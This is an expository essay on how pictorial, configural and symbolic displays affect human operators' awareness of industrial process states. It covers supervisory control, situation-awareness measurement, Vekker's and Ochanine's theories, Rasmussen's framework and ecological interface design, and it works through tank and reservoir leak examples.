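# Pictorial and symbolic displays for operators of automated systems, and whether operators perceive the state of the process

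## Watching a process through its displays

An operator display is a panel or screen that presents measurements from a machine or an industrial process, such as an aircraft or a refinery, to the person responsible for running it. A designer can use digits, words and coloured signs whose meaning the operator has learned, or can draw a diagram of the pipes, a dial, or a graph whose shape changes with the process. For more than fifty years, engineers and psychologists have studied how that choice affects the operator's knowledge of the process state, which is the actual condition of the system at a given moment, including its levels, flows, temperatures and valve positions, and how they are changing. The choice matters most when something goes wrong that nobody planned for, because the operator then has little except the display to work from.

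### Supervisory control

In most of these places, automatic controllers adjust the valves and pumps, while a person monitors the controllers and steps in when needed. Engineers call this work supervisory control, by analogy with managing people. As Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) explain in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary form. In the strict sense of the term, the computer "closes the loop" itself. It measures the process through sensors and acts on it through valves or motors, with only general authorisation from the person in charge. In a looser sense, the term also covers a computer that only condenses data for a display or expands a short command into many small actions. The operator may be unable to tell which kind of computer is at work, since everything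 he or she sees and does passes through it.

Sheridan and Hennessy list five things a supervisor does: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene when necessary, and learn from the experience. Even an elevator operator who sees a passenger hurrying over and presses the "door open" button is a supervisor, because the operator is overriding an automatic system. The elevator operator can see the passenger, but a reactor operator has to act on the condition of coolant that is out of sight. In a nuclear plant, the emergency systems start automatically in extreme cases, but the crew must take the follow-up actions and handle the less threatening failures itself.

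Rasmussen and Goodstein (1972) wrote in *Experiments on data presentation to process operators in diagnostic tasks* that the process operator "works in a symbolic world", picking the relevant data out of a great many, decoding them, and turning them into actions. They worked at Risø, a Danish research establishment with its own reactors, and found that the procedures operators used differed greatly from the ones designers imagined. On a traditional control panel, operators normally judged whether each dial's pointer stood in its usual place instead of reading the number, and they saw a well-arranged group of pointers as a pattern. A dial's position on the panel also gave some indication of which part of the plant it belonged to. Early computer screens replaced the dials with lists of digits, which Rasmussen and Goodstein thought a bad substitute in many conditions.

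Computers also changed how much of the process an operator could see at once. An operator in front of a wall of dials could scan many square feet of panel. At the experimental console that Rasmussen and Goodstein's department built for a reactor called DR 2, the operator instead selected a picture, examined it, and selected another. According to the *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (2020), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses to review American control rooms, a nuclear plant has hundreds or even thousands of display pages. Only a few fit on the screens at once. Sheridan and Hennessy concluded that no supervisor can be aware of every event in such a system. Layers of automation hide much of what happens beneath them, which is efficient in normal operation but makes the plant very hard to understand when something goes wrong.

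### One tank, three displays

Suppose a tank holds cooling water and has one pipe in and one pipe out. Sensors measure the flow in each pipe and the height of the water, and a computer works out how far the level has moved in the last minute. At one particular moment a list on the operator's screen looks like this:

| Measurement | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Inflow | 12.0 litres per second | green |
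| Outflow | 9.0 litres per second | green |
| Level | 2.14 metres | green |
| Change in level, last minute | −3 centimetres | green |

The list is a **symbolic display**, meaning that its signs stand for the process by convention. The digits "12.0" do not resemble moving water, and someone who had never learned Arabic numerals could get nothing from them. The colours are also conventional, since the operator has learned that green means "within normal limits", amber "close to a limit" and red "outside". A fixed set of distinguishable signs, each with an assigned meaning, is a **code alphabet**. Designers can build one from colours, digits, shapes, sizes, patterns, flashing or sounds. The list is also a **single-sensor-single-indicator display**, because each measurement has its own indicator and the operator must combine them. Every light in the list is green, but the numbers are inconsistent,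 because they show more water entering the tank than leaving it while the level falls.

A second screen could show the same four numbers on a drawing of the tank, with blue filling it up to the 2.14-metre mark, a pipe with a pump symbol leading in, a pipe with a valve symbol leading out, and each value printed beside the part it belongs to. This is a **mimic diagram**, a schematic drawing of the plant's equipment and pipes marked with current values. It is a kind of **pictorial display**, which shows the process through shapes, positions or geometry that correspond to it. The correspondence is only partial. The digits beside the pipes are as symbolic as those in the list, and so, more or less, is the pump sign, which most people would not recognise as a pump. The NRC accordingly defines a mimic as a format that combines graphics with letters and numbers. Unlike the list, the drawing shows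 location, so an operator can see which pump feeds the tank and which valve would shut it off. But the problem with the water is hardly easier to spot, because the operator still has to compare a number on the left of the picture with one on the right and remember which way the level should be going.

A third screen shows the inflow as a horizontal bar at the top and the outflow as a horizontal bar at the bottom. Both bars start from the same left-hand edge, and their lengths are proportional to the flows. A straight line joins their right-hand ends. When the flows are equal, the line is vertical and the level should hold steady. When more water comes in than goes out, the top of the line leans to the right and the level should rise. When more goes out, the top leans to the left and the level should fall. Next to the bars, a vertical scale marks the present level, and an arrow shows how it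 moved over the last minute. At the moment in question, the top of the line leans to the right, but the arrow points down.

This is a **configural display**, a graph that combines several variables in one figure so that its overall shape shows a relation among them. The slope of the line depends on both bars, and the NRC's guidelines call such a property an emergent feature. The separate values remain visible, unlike in what the NRC calls an integral display, such as an icon whose appearance changes with the result of a calculation on hidden values. A common configural display is a polygon with one corner per variable, where each corner's distance from the centre shows that variable's value and the overall shape summarises them.

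The mimic and the graph are both pictures, but the mimic shows equipment and the graph shows a relation, in this case the rule that water entering an intact tank must either leave it or raise its level. The graph shows no pumps or valves, so an operator who noticed the mismatch would have to turn to the mimic to find out what to close. *Graphical interfaces to complex systems* offers a single criterion for designing such graphs, which is that the geometric constraints of a good graphical display reflect the functional constraints of the process. The line between the bars meets this criterion because the two flows alone determine how it leans.

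Bennett and Flach (2013), in *Configural and Pictorial Displays*, use "pictorial" only for icons that work as metaphors, like those on a mobile phone, and recommend configural displays for domains governed by physical laws, such as process control. Their definition excludes the tank graph, but the wider one used here includes it. The important distinction here is between a picture of equipment and a picture of relations.

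All three screens show sensor readings, and a sensor can fail. The mismatch on the graph may come from a leak, whose size can be calculated from the same readings and the tank's cross-sectional area, but a faulty flow meter or level gauge would produce it too. The operator can see from the graph that the readings cannot all be correct if the tank is sound, but must still find out why. The example also favours the graph, because the fault happens to break the relation that the graph shows. For an operator who only wants to know whether the level is above two metres, the digits are quicker.

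### Finding out what an operator knows

Testing whether real operators notice the mismatch sooner on one screen than on another requires a way to measure what a person knows about a process. Much of this research uses the term situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening in a system, what it means and what will probably happen next. The engineer Mica Endsley gave the idea its standard form in 1995, with three levels. In the tank example, level 1 is perceiving that the tank's level is falling, level 2 is understanding that it should not be falling, given the flows, and level 3 is foreseeing that the tank will run empty unless somebody acts.

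The most direct way to test whether operators perceive the state of a process is to stop it and ask them, which in practice requires a simulator. The experimenter freezes the simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screens and asks, for example, whether the level in a tank is rising or falling and where it will be in five minutes. Experts with full knowledge of the situation supply the correct answers. The best-known version of this method is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 earlier reviews covering at least 477 studies. It recommends waiting at least three minutes before the first freeze, spacing freezes randomly three to six minutes apart, limiting each to two minutes, and asking about ten to fifteen questions. It found better evidence for SAGAT than for any rival method.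 In 94% of the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, it detected the difference the researchers had predicted, though this figure assumes that the predicted differences were real. The favourable evidence also comes from reviews by a single author, although they cover more than 200 studies by many different researchers.

The questions in a freeze test may remind operators of things they had not been thinking about. Operators who do not remember a value but know exactly where to find it also get no credit, because the screens are blank. When Rasmussen and Goodstein asked electronics technicians to think aloud while tracing faults in television sets and oscilloscopes, the technicians made a rapid stream of good-or-bad judgements and seemed to remember only the verdicts, not the readings. Technicians like these would look ignorant if asked for the exact reading but not if asked whether it was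 normal, so the result depends a good deal on which questions are asked.

Other researchers leave the simulation running and the screens lit, ask one question at a time, and record how long the answer takes as well as whether it is right. They usually use the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which lets operators postpone a question until they are ready. Because the screens stay lit, operators get credit for knowing where to look. But they postpone questions until they are less busy, so the scores partly measure workload. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, Endsley (2021) found SPAM clearly less sensitive than SAGAT, with a sensitivity of 64%. SPAM was also more disruptive. Moens and colleagues report that it harmed performance or raised workload in six of 15 studies, compared with none of 11 for SAGAT.

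Many display experiments measure what operators do without questioning them about their awareness. Detection time, the interval between the start of a fault and the operator's first report of it, is easy to record but hard to interpret. An operator may report a fault quickly only because an alarm lit up, or slowly because they saw the change early and waited to be sure. Diagnosis accuracy, a score for how correctly the operator names the cause, is a closer measure of understanding. But it applies only when there is a fault to diagnose, and an operator can reach a correct answer by matching symptoms to a familiar case. This habit fails in an unanticipated event, a fault that the designers did not foresee and for which no procedure exists. Rasmussen and Goodstein's technicians switched to a familiar routine as soon as one seemed to apply, even when evidence that it would be inefficient was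 in plain view.

Researchers have also had experts watch nuclear crews handle a scenario and score their actions. This suits complicated situations where no single number measures success. But the experts can observe only behaviour, so a crew that follows the right procedure without knowing why earns the same marks as one that knows. The same problem occurs in medicine, where trained observers rate surgeons and anaesthetists. Moens and colleagues found that these ratings were often less reliable for awareness than for skills such as communication.

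Eye tracking runs continuously without interrupting the operator. Cameras record where the operator looks and for how long. These records capture level 1 at best, because a person can look straight at a falling reading without seeing its significance. Of ten studies that combined eye tracking with SAGAT or a variant of it, four found a significant correlation between at least one eye measure and the SAGAT scores. Eye movements also change with workload, emotion and the task itself.

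The easiest method is to ask operators afterwards how well they understood the situation. Their answers mostly don't agree with the results of the freeze tests. They seem to reflect confidence, and they are more favorable when the session has gone well, whatever the operators actually knew. Operators liking a new display may therefore not show that it helps them understand the process.

### Awareness and performance

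Some critics doubt that situation awareness is a separate thing that a person can have or lose. Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, accepted the term as a description but warned against using it as a cause, because the reasoning easily becomes circular: the operator's error is explained by lost situation awareness, and the error is also the evidence for the loss. Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015), in *Situation awareness*, trace the later dispute. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel called the concept a "folk model", a common-sense label that explains nothing, and Dekker later linked it to a habit of blaming individuals for the faults of badly designed systems. Endsley replied that the concept is distinct and well supported, helps designers identify what to improve, and implies no blame.

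Researchers can avoid this circularity by measuring awareness on its own, as a freeze test does, and then checking how well it correlates with performance. The two seem to be only loosely related. Bakdash (2021) and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory gathered 678 associations from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. That corresponds to about 7% of the variation in performance. Individual results plausibly ranged from −0.15 to 0.60. Endsley had earlier reached a more favourable view, but Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, objected that Endsley's synthesis selected results by their statistical significance, which inflates the average. A newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*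 (2026), found a moderate positive association, so the disagreement is now mostly about how strong the link is.

A loose link between awareness and performance makes it harder to predict performance from awareness, but it suggests that the two are different and that a display could improve one without the other. For example, an operator may know that a tank is leaking but have no valve that would stop it, or may keep the plant safe by following a procedure without ever finding out about the leak.

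## Theory: how a code and an image represent a process

The list and the graph of the leaking tank hold the same readings, so if operators learn more from the graph, the reason must be its form. Lev Vekker, a psychologist at Leningrad University, published an account of that difference in 1963. The US government's translation, *A Comparative Analysis of Psychic Control and Regulation in Automata* (1963), misprints his name as "Bakker", but Belomestnova and Loginova's bibliography of his works, *Библиография работ Л.М. Веккера*, lists the article as his. Vekker's early experiments were on touch. He came to treat every mental process as a special kind of signal, subject to the same general laws as signals in nerves and machines (Loginova 2019, *Psychology Theorist Leo Vekker*).

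### Codes and images

In Vekker's account, any signal is a set of elements whose order corresponds to that of its source. A code only has to be isomorphic to its source, meaning that each element of the signal corresponds to one element of the source, and each change from one element to another in the signal corresponds to one such change in the source. The material of the elements and their arrangement in space or time don't matter. If the green, amber and red on the operator's screen were replaced with the numbers 1, 2 and 3, or with three musical notes, the code would carry the same amount of information.

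An image must meet two further conditions. Its elements must physically reproduce properties of the source's elements, and their arrangement must reproduce the source's arrangement, as in a photograph. Every image is therefore also a code, but most codes are not images. Vekker gives the example of a television picture drawn out into a single line. The line is still a code, because every point corresponds to a point in the original, but it is no longer an image, and nobody can see the scene in it.

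Vekker used the distinction to explain a difference between people and the automatic machines of his day. Designers had to build a machine's movements at least partly into its working parts, whereas a human hand can follow the outline of almost anything within reach. Vekker argued that because the hand's anatomy contains no programme of movements, the programme must come from information. The nerve signals that drive the muscles cannot supply it, because people who practise a skill do not settle into one fixed series of movements. He concluded that it comes from perception, which can guide a hand around an object only if it reproduces the object's shape. Such an image contains many possible paths to the object, so if something blocks one, the person takes another. Vekker attributed the reliability of human control to these spare paths.

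Remote control upsets this arrangement. As machines took over the physical work, workers' movements shrank to operating controls on a panel, and they learned about the process from dial readings, signs and diagrams. Their eyes and hands still deal with objects that have shapes, but the objects are now the panel and its knobs. Vekker thought this contradiction was pushing technology in two opposite directions. Where a person stays in control, designers make the information more like the thing itself, with television, radar pictures and three-dimensional diagrams, and try to make the operator's movements match what he or she sees. Where they aim for full automation, they replace everything with coded signals and an algorithm, and eventually remove the operator too. He noticed that technical systems turn codes back into pictures only where a person receives them, while automatic controllers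 convert one code into another.

This argument hardly accounts for the supervisor, who works in a plant where automation has already taken over control and must still understand it when it fails. It has other weaknesses too. Vekker accepted that nerves carry pulses, which are a code, and he listed how the brain turns them into an image as an open problem. But if a brain can build an image out of a code, the code must have contained all the information in the image. Likewise, anyone who knows the length of each row can rebuild the picture from the television line. Engineers have since built robots that steer their arms by computing on camera pictures stored as strings of numbers, so codes can guide flexible movement. A person who receives a code still has to do decoding work that an image would have spared, and this weaker claim is enough for display design.

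It is also unclear how far the argument applies beyond movement. An operator who presses a button to shut a distant valve does not need a picture of the valve to guide the finger, and a process state usually has no outline to copy. A bar on the tank graph does not share the liquid's wetness or movement, so it fails Vekker's condition about physical properties. Yet a longer bar does mean a greater flow, and the line between the bars tilts more as the difference between the two flows grows. The graph keeps the structure of a relation among quantities. Vekker was thinking of shapes in space and did not discuss this case. Even his example of a photograph is slightly awkward, because a photograph flattens a solid scene and he held that losing a dimension damages an image. He admitted in a note that it was still necessary to work out which transformations an image can undergo and still be an image.

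### The operative image

Dimitri Ochanine (or Oshanin), who ran a laboratory in Moscow, concluded from practical work that the best display is not the one that keeps the most of the object's structure. In power stations he found that operators used only some of the information on their panels, and that the engineers' complete diagram of the plant got in their way. According to a Russian biographical essay, *Дмитрий Александрович Ошанин*, he said he stumbled on the problem while studying the assembly of television sets and the design of control panels for power stations. Teiger (2013), in *Presentación esquemática del concepto de representación en ergonomía*, repeats a story Ochanine liked to tell, in which the idea came from a snow-covered Moscow square where the paths people had trodden bore no relation to the architect's geometrical walks.

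Ochanine used the term "operative image" for the selective mental image of an object that a person forms for a task and that guides their actions on the object. He contrasted it with the cognitive image, which reflects all the object's accessible properties and improves as it becomes more complete. An operative image should instead obstruct the person as little as possible. It leaves out whatever has no value for the action, especially when the person must respond quickly, and exaggerates the points that matter most for the task. Ochanine did not consider this distortion an error, though an engineer may find the result monstrous. Teiger gives the example of taxi drivers, who picture the main streets they have learned from experience differently from the secondary ones. When Ochanine redrew the diagram of a power station's oil circuit, he put the oil and water pumps together in one conspicuous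 line because they were the operator's main means of changing anything. In his own trials, operators did better with such diagrams than with the standard kind.

The operative image also combines the object's present condition with the condition the person wants. *L'image opérative de Dimitri Ochanine en contexte* (Weill-Fassina, 2016) discusses an article in which Ochanine described an active comparison between external signals and information the person already has. A low level on the screen therefore means one thing to an operator filling a tank and another to one emptying it, so no single image can suit everyone. A designer knows that command A produces effect B, while an operator wants effect B and needs to know which command to give. Maintenance staff and field operators have different images again, all of them partial.

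Ochanine's view is hard to reconcile with Vekker's. An economical image leaves out the spare paths that Vekker valued, and operators may need the missing detail in an unanticipated event. Teiger notes a related problem. Action keeps an operative image fresh, but rare incidents give operators little practice. Weill-Fassina adds that the term "operative image" blurs the difference between the picture on the panel and the image in the operator's mind. The difference matters for design. Operators ignore most of a diagram, but this does not prove that the diagram should omit those parts, since operators can select what they need and a different fault may require a different selection. French psychologists later preferred the term "functional representation", partly because it allowed for a person transforming one image or moving between several.

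Oboznov, Chernetskaya and Bessonova (2017), in *Structure of conceptual models in the senior operating staff*, treat the "conceptual model", an operator's mental picture of the workflow, as much the same thing as the operative image. They asked 64 senior reactor operators at Russian nuclear plants to rate the strength of the links between 32 features of their plant, including jobs, duties, equipment and measurements. Three experts rated each operator's efficiency. Operators who reported more strong links between the reactor side and the turbine side tended to get higher ratings. For the best-rated, the features fell into five groups, the largest joining 12 reactor features to 6 turbine features. For the worst-rated, they fell into ten small groups, nearly all confined to one side of the plant. All the operators rated the same 32 features but differed in how they linked them, which supports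 Ochanine's emphasis on structure more than his emphasis on brevity. This is only a correlation, though, and the study did not vary the display.

### Routine work and rare faults

In the dispute over how much an image should contain, Rasmussen and Goodstein's position is roughly that the answer depends on how often a situation arises. In frequent tasks, the operator goes by "the expression on the face" of the system and takes in many readings at once, more or less as a driver does. In a rare fault, the operator has to reason step by step about what is happening inside the plant, using conscious thought, which is slow and cannot hold much. A car's dashboard and a test bench for diagnosing cars need different instruments, but the console in most plants has to serve both purposes. Because people adapt to almost any layout in familiar work, Rasmussen and Goodstein expected the layout to matter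 most in unique, dangerous events.

Their case against lists of digits follows from this. The pointer patterns of a traditional panel suit the quick kind of reading, whereas an operator has to take in digits one by one. Digits also support diagnosis poorly, because an operator who shares the technicians' habit of switching to a familiar routine may stop halfway down a list. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett had described this switch as a point of no return. When the routine failed, the technicians tended to repeat it more carefully instead of going back to the evidence. A display that groups related readings and marks their normal values would at least let the operator base the first guess on all the evidence.

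The experimental console at the DR 2 reactor applied this idea. One screen showed three independent measurements of reactor power side by side. Another showed a plan of the reactor hall and cellar, with a cross at each radiation detector that grew longer as the radiation increased. Operators could get an exact figure at any time, but only by touching a symbol in the picture with a light pen. The designers meant this to slow down reflex reactions to one or two instruments. It is unclear whether this worked, because the reactor staff had not yet begun to use the console to follow start-ups when Rasmussen and Goodstein wrote. Much of their reasoning rested on studies of people repairing electronic equipment, and they warned that the detailed results did not transfer directly to control rooms.

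Patterns are also a questionable remedy for hasty recognition, because people readily recognise patterns and may mistake a new fault for an old one that looks similar.

### Signals, signs and symbols

Rasmussen's *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) distinguishes three levels of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour runs without conscious control, as in riding a bicycle. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a situation and applies a stored rule, which may come from experience, a colleague or a written procedure. Knowledge-based behaviour is needed when no stored rule applies. The person sets an explicit goal, uses their understanding of the system to predict what different plans would do, and chooses among them.

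Rasmussen links each level to a different way of taking in information. At the skill level, people treat information as signals, continuous data about space and time that directly steer a movement. At the rule level, they treat it as signs, which trigger or adjust an action they already know. At the knowledge level, they treat it as symbols, which stand for the system's properties and which people can reason with. This meaning of "symbol" differs from the one in "symbolic display", since Rasmussen would call a digit a sign if it only triggers a habit, and a drawing a symbol if someone reasons from it.

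His example is a flowmeter on a pipe with a valve. When an operator holds the flow at a set value by continuously correcting the gap between the pointer and the set point, the pointer is a signal. The operator may also use the pointer as a sign, by following rules. If the valve is open and the pointer is away from its set point, the operator adjusts the flow. If the valve is shut and the pointer is not where it should rest, the operator recalibrates the meter. If the pointer still shows a flow through the closed valve after recalibration, the same reading becomes a symbol, because the rules no longer help and the operator has to work out what could cause it, perhaps a leak.

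Rasmussen concluded that how a person reads a display generally depends on their intentions and expectations, not on the display's form. Switching from one kind of reading to another is hard. He illustrated this with an operator from Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant whose reactor partly melted in 1979. The operator told Congress that the crew had been trying to determine which procedure to follow in a situation for which nobody had written one.

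Rasmussen still thought the form of a display mattered, and he wanted designers to predict which kind of behaviour a format would encourage and then check whether it did. In the tank example, form matters but does not decide how an operator uses the display. An operator who has seen the line lean one way and the arrow point the other a dozen times will treat the combination as a sign that means "call maintenance". The graph does not prevent this, but it shows the flows and the level, so an operator who stops to think can still reason from it. A green light on its own offers nothing further to reason about. Vicente and Rasmussen later used these levels as the basis for ecological interface design, a method that aims to make a system's physical laws and purposes visible. In *On Applying the Skills, Rules, Knowledge Framework to Interface Design*, they ask that an interface support all three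 levels and never force people to a higher one than the task demands.

The scheme describes categories and does not predict how quickly or accurately people will respond. Rasmussen derived much of it from people thinking aloud, and he acknowledged that such reports may not reveal the mental process. He also thought the knowledge level was especially hard to study by experiment because well-practised routines keep interfering with reasoning.

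### What digits and words do better

Despite the complaints about digital lists, an operator can work out a great deal from numbers. In the tank example, 12.0 litres per second come in, 9.0 go out, and the level falls 3 centimetres in a minute. If the tank's floor measures 20 square metres, the tank loses 600 litres a minute, or 10 litres per second. Since the inflow exceeds the outflow by 3 litres per second, the leak must be 13 litres per second. That is more than the inflow, so shutting the outlet valve would slow the fall without stopping it. But if the true fall were 2.6 centimetres, which the screen would round to 3, the leak would be about 11.7 litres per second and shutting the valve would stop the fall. To decide what to do, the operator needs the fall to one more decimal place, which no operator could read off the slope of a line.

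Symbols are also compact because a code need not keep the dimensions of its source, which is the same property that made Vekker rank codes below images. A single line of text can give a pump's number, its speed, the time of its last failure and the name of the person repairing it. A picture would need a separate visual feature for each of these, and would soon run out of features.

A drawing can show that a valve is closed, but it needs an agreed mark to show that the controller has ordered the valve to close and no sensor has confirmed the movement, or that either a leak or a faulty meter would explain the readings. Negation, doubt, conditions and reasons all need language or something like it. Rasmussen likewise noted that people can use natural language to talk about a system at any level, from the material of a pipe to the purpose of the whole plant. He added that this generality makes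 it easy for readers to lose track of which level the words refer to. A message such as "cooling available" might mean that a pump has power, that water is flowing, or that heat is leaving the reactor.

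## Theory: displays that show physical laws

People can describe a plant at many levels, so a designer has to choose which ones to show on the screen. Rasmussen and the engineer Kim Vicente proposed a method for making this choice in 1989, called ecological interface design. It gives priority to the system's purposes and physical laws. The word "ecological" comes from the work of the American psychologist James Gibson, who held that animals see directly what their surroundings allow them to do. He called these possibilities affordances. On this view, a person sees that a ledge is good for sitting on without estimating its height.

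Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, trace the method to reviews at Risø of 29 serious cases in the nuclear industry and 100 air accidents. The errors behind these accidents arose in situations that the designers had not foreseen. Designers usually list possible events and work out what information each one requires, which makes no provision for events missing from the list. Vicente and Rasmussen wanted to display relations that hold whatever the event.

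### Fifteen meters and a shoelace

Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, argue against the single-sensor-single-indicator display by asking the reader to imagine tying a shoe with one. The person cannot see or touch the shoe, and types commands to a pair of robot arms. A panel of fifteen meters shows the three spatial coordinates of each lace, each arm and the shoe. Although the meters show every position, it would be very hard to tell from them whether a loop had closed or a lace had snapped.

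Vicente and Rasmussen admitted that they were exaggerating. The example combines two handicaps, scattered readings and typed commands, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the display. A camera pointed at the shoe would solve much of the problem, but in a process plant no camera can show the balance between the heat entering a reservoir and the heat leaving it. The example is therefore a better argument for pictures of equipment than for pictures of relations.

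Their case for pictures of relations rests more on a distinction that the psychologist Sverker Runeson drew in 1977 between "rote" and "smart" instruments. A ruler, which is a rote instrument, measures only length, but with the right formula a person can use it to find the area of a triangle or the volume of a box. With a polar planimeter, which is a smart instrument, the user traces the outline of a flat shape and reads off the area without measuring a length or knowing a formula, but the planimeter is useless for nearly everything else. Runeson thought perception worked like a collection of smart instruments.

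A single-sensor-single-indicator display shows each sensor's measurement on its own indicator. In normal operation, an operator with enough knowledge and time can, in principle, calculate everything important from these measurements. During a fault this may be impossible, because an important quantity may depend on something that no sensor measures. Replacing the dials with a computer screen does not change this if the screen still shows a separate number for each sensor.

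### The levels of a plant

Vicente and Rasmussen chose which relations to display using Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy, which describes the same system at several levels, each in different terms. For any function in the hierarchy, the level above gives the reason for it and the level below gives the means of carrying it out.

They applied the method to DURESS (Dual Reservoir System Simulation), a computer simulation of a small plant. Two feedwater streams, each with one pump and three valves, supply two reservoirs, each with its own heater. The operator has to keep one reservoir at 40 °C and the other at 20 °C, with enough water in each to meet a demand that the operator does not control. Every control takes effect after a delay. Heating a reservoir while it is empty or letting it overflow damages it.

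| Level | What it covers in DURESS | Does a drawing of the pipes show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Enough water at 40 °C and 20 °C to meet demand | Yes |
| Abstract function | The balances of mass and energy in each reservoir | No |
| Generalised function | Flows of water, heating, storage of water and heat | No |
| Physical function | Settings of the valves, pumps and heaters | Yes |
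| Physical form | Layout and appearance of the components | Yes |

The plant is hard to run because of the links between the levels. A feedwater stream brings in water and heat, so one valve affects both balances. Either stream can supply either reservoir, so the operator can work around a blocked pump, but opening a valve for one reservoir can take water from the other.

Vicente and Rasmussen also claimed that the hierarchy matches how people solve problems. They cited studies in which researchers had fitted the spoken reasoning of chess masters, programmers, electronics repairers and nuclear operators onto it. In nearly all of them, people started with general functions and narrowed down to parts. This is fairly weak support, because most of what people say while solving a practical problem would probably fit a scheme with levels running from purposes to objects.

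### What the pipe drawing leaves out

A properly working plant obeys constraints that come from physical laws and from how engineers built it. Vicente and Rasmussen treat a fault as something that breaks at least one of these constraints. An operator can see that a constraint is broken only if the display includes every variable in it. Nobody knows in advance which constraint will break, so the display has to cover all those relevant to the plant's goals.

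A mimic diagram of DURESS fails this requirement. It shows how far each valve is open but not how much water flows through it, so a blocked open valve looks the same as a working one. Vicente and Rasmussen's display has a bar beside each valve that shows the flow. If a valve became blocked, its flow bar would drop to zero while its setting still read "open".

Adding flow readings would supply the missing numbers, but the operator would still have to do the arithmetic, as with the earlier tank mimic. The layout of a pipe drawing shows the order in which the parts connect, but the length of a pipe on the screen is unrelated to the amount of water in it. A leaking reservoir therefore looks the same as an intact one, except for the digits.

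### A leak in numbers

Suppose one reservoir receives 6 litres per second from one stream and 4 from the other, while 8 litres per second flow out to meet demand. Its volume reads 600 litres, and a minute later 630. An operator with only digits has to take five steps to find the leak:

1. Add the inflows: 6 + 4 = 10 litres per second.
2. Subtract the outflow: 10 − 8 = 2 litres per second, the rate at which the volume should rise.
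3. Recall the earlier volume and subtract it from the present one: 630 − 600 = 30 litres.
4. Divide by the time that has passed: 30 ÷ 60 = 0.5 litres per second, the rate at which it does rise.
5. Compare the two rates: 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 litres per second, which the reservoir is losing.

The arithmetic is easy, but the third step needs a number that may no longer be on the screen. Also, little prompts the operator to start the calculation. More water is coming in than going out and the volume is rising, which looks normal unless someone checks the rate and finds that 90 litres have disappeared in a minute.

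The balance graph in DURESS works like the earlier tank graph, here with a line joining an inflow bar of 10 units to an outflow bar of 8. Vicente and Rasmussen derived its shape from the equation for the mass of water in a reservoir:

dV/dt = (W_in − W_out) / ρ

Here V is the volume, W_in and W_out are the flows in kilograms per second, and ρ is the density of water, about one kilogram per litre. The horizontal distance between the two ends of the line equals W_in − W_out, so the line's slope represents the rate at which the volume should change. They compared the figure to a funnel, which fills when the top is wider than the bottom.

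The graph is less striking here than for the earlier tank, because the line and the volume both show a rise, and the only sign of trouble is that the volume is rising too slowly. On a scale 10 centimetres tall that stands for 1,000 litres, the marker moves 3 millimetres in a minute when it should move 12. Few people would notice that by eye. A designer could make it obvious by drawing a second line from the lower end of the first, sloped in proportion to the measured change in volume. The two lines would coincide if the reservoir were sound, but here their upper ends would be 1.5 units apart, which is the size of the leak.

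Errors in the flow meters can look like leaks. If each of the three meters could be wrong by 0.4 litres per second, a reservoir with no leak might seem to gain or lose as much as 1.2. A leak of 1.5 would stand out, but a leak of 1 would not. Hiding small mismatches on the display therefore hides small leaks too, but showing every mismatch gives operators reason to ignore them. Vicente and Rasmussen listed noisy sensors among the unsolved problems of their method, along with the fact that no engineer knows the exact equations of a real plant.

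### Water and heat together

The temperature of a reservoir depends on both balances, according to the equation

T = E / (V ρ c)

where E is the heat energy stored in the water and c is the specific heat, the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree. E changes much as the volume does. The feedwater and the heater add to it, and the water flowing out takes some away:

dE/dt = heat from feedwater + heat from heater − heat in outflow

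Because V appears in the equation for temperature, an operator who changes the volume usually changes the temperature too. Suppose a reservoir holds 1,000 litres at its target temperature of 40 °C. With c at 4.2 kilojoules per litre per degree, and counting energy from 0 °C, it stores 1,000 × 4.2 × 40 = 168,000 kilojoules. The operator adds 200 litres of feedwater at 10 °C, which brings another 8,400 kilojoules. The reservoir now stores more energy, 176,400 kilojoules, but its temperature has fallen to 176,400 ÷ (1,200 × 4.2) = 35 °C, five degrees below the target.

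Letting water out does not change the temperature at once, because the water that leaves takes its share of the heat with it. But the heater then has less water to warm, so the same setting raises the temperature. Changing the heater setting does not affect the volume, so it makes sense to settle the volume first and the temperature afterwards. Vicente and Rasmussen cite a 1986 study by Neville Moray and colleagues of a similar simulated system, in which most people found this strategy after 12 trials.

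The designers expected operators to find the cause of a temperature drift sooner on their display, which has a third graph between the water and energy balances. A horizontal line runs from the stored energy to a diagonal, and a vertical line runs from there down to the temperature scale. The volume of water sets the slope of the diagonal. More water makes it steeper, so the same energy gives a lower temperature. If the temperature drifts and the diagonal has moved, the cause is in the water balance. If the diagonal has not moved, the operator checks the energy balance to see whether the heat coming in or going out has changed. The display shades the heat from the feedwater and the heater separately, which narrows the search further.

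Unlike the water balance, this graph cannot reveal a wrong reading. A real plant would have no meter for stored energy, so the computer would have to calculate it from the measured volume and temperature. The three quantities would then always agree on the screen, even if the thermometer was broken. The graph can still help operators learn how the plant works, but to reveal a wrong reading, the display has to compare the change in stored energy with separate measurements of the heat entering and leaving. Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledged that sensors may not exist for some of the higher-level quantities and suggested that analytical techniques might supply the values, but such techniques do not add an independent check.

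### How direct is "direct perception"?

Vicente and Rasmussen gave designers one principle for each of Rasmussen's three levels of behaviour. For skill-based behaviour, operators should be able to act directly on the display, for example by dragging a valve's marker to a new setting. For rule-based behaviour, each constraint in the plant should have one consistent visual cue. For knowledge-based behaviour, the display should show the whole abstraction hierarchy, so that an operator facing an unfamiliar situation can reason from it without remembering it.

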